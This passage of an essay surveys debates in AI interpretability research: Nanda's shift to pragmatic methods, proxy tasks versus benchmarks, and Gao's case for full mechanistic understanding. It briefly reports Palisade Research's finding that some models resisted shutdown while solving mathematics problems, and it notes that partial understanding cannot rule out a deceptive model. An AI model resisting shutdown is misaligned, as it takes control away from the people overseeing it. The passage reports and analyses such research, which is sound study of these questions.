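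Nanda had already said in the July interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. He had once hoped for a low chance of an enormous benefit, and now expects a high chance of a medium-sized one. He thinks models are too complicated and messy for anyone to understand them completely before companies deploy very powerful ones. Even someone who understood 90% of a model couldn't guarantee that it wasn't deceptive, since the deception might be in the other 10%. He doesn't think any other method can give that guarantee either.

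His view carries weight because he spent years on the approach he now doubts, but it is still a judgement about what researchers will achieve in time. The team says it can't rule out achieving the ambitious goals with more time and investment. It also acknowledges that its proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

### Maturity or a return to scores?

The turn looks like a sign of maturity when compared with AI before benchmarks, when schools of thought had no test that could settle their disputes. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could advance without much theory because everyone could see predictions improving, and that explainability lacks such a signal. A proxy task provides one. Researchers can also be badly wrong about an explanation that seems convincing. Nanda gives the example of ROME, a method used to edit a language model so that it placed the Eiffel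 Tower in Rome and even gave directions there. The method seemed to have replaced a stored fact. But if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". The edit had added a very strong signal and left the old fact in place.

Simple methods can also explain why models behave as they do. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models resisted being shut down while solving mathematics problems. Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems. When he told them that allowing the shutdown was more important, they stopped resisting. Without examining any neurons, he had proposed an explanation, predicted what would follow from it and tested the prediction, much as Diaz-Rodriguez recommends.

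But this is understanding of behaviour, and it depends on models that write out their reasoning honestly. It also shows how the pragmatic approach may lead researchers to stop as soon as something works, often before they learn what the model computes. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that a field can't pursue both understanding and a measurable result, because the measurable result takes over. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks predicts the same thing if researchers get more credit for the task that is easier to measure.

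A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries rarely come from planning for impact, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The team does leave room for curiosity, but it recommends that researchers limit the time they spend exploring and then check their findings on a proxy task, which it says needn't be a "boring benchmark". The risk that proxy tasks will become new benchmarks to chase seems small while each project chooses a new one, but would grow if many groups competed on the same task.

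Some supporters of interpretability also measure its success by benchmark scores. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts lists cases where it led to better models, starting with two researchers who used it in 2013 to find a record-setting ImageNet classifier. This may persuade people who build models, but it encourages them to judge an explanation by how much it raises a model's score.

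### The case for continued ambition

In December 2025, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered the pessimists in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares practical methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages, because each experiment gives only a few bits of information. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what is happening and notice assumptions she didn't know she had made. He also expects knowledge of why a method works to carry over to future models better than a fix nobody understands.

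He thinks progress has been faster than the critics acknowledge. In 2022 researchers described a circuit for a simple language task. It contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

The team also used a stricter test of whether the circuit was enough to produce the behaviour. They replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average and checked that the model still did the task. Earlier researchers averaged over examples of the task, so the average could still contain useful hints, such as that the next word should be a name. Gao's team averaged over all the training data, which removes most of these hints.

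The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, as Gao partly acknowledges, because his team trained new models to have few connections, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. He guesses that the technique will extend to existing models, but no one has shown this yet. His next goal is a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. One commenter doubted that a person could ever fully understand a powerful model, since it absorbs so much detail about the world. Another difficulty is that when a researcher switches off some parts of a network, others take over, which makes it hard to establish what any one part does.

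Others have kept working towards the ambitious goal in 2026. Researchers held a workshop on applying statistical physics to it, and Goodfire bases its plans for designing models on the claim that its tools can already divide a model into meaningful parts. The results on sparse autoencoders give reason to doubt how complete that division is, though Goodfire says it isn't committed to any one technique. AlgZoo, a collection published that January, sets a more modest challenge because it includes models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

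Gao thinks the way researchers get credit is part of the problem even within interpretability. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker tests. Someone who moves to a stricter test may do much better work but produce a circuit that looks no more impressive than the previous one, and few people want to write that paper. Gao wants the field to give much more credit for rigour.
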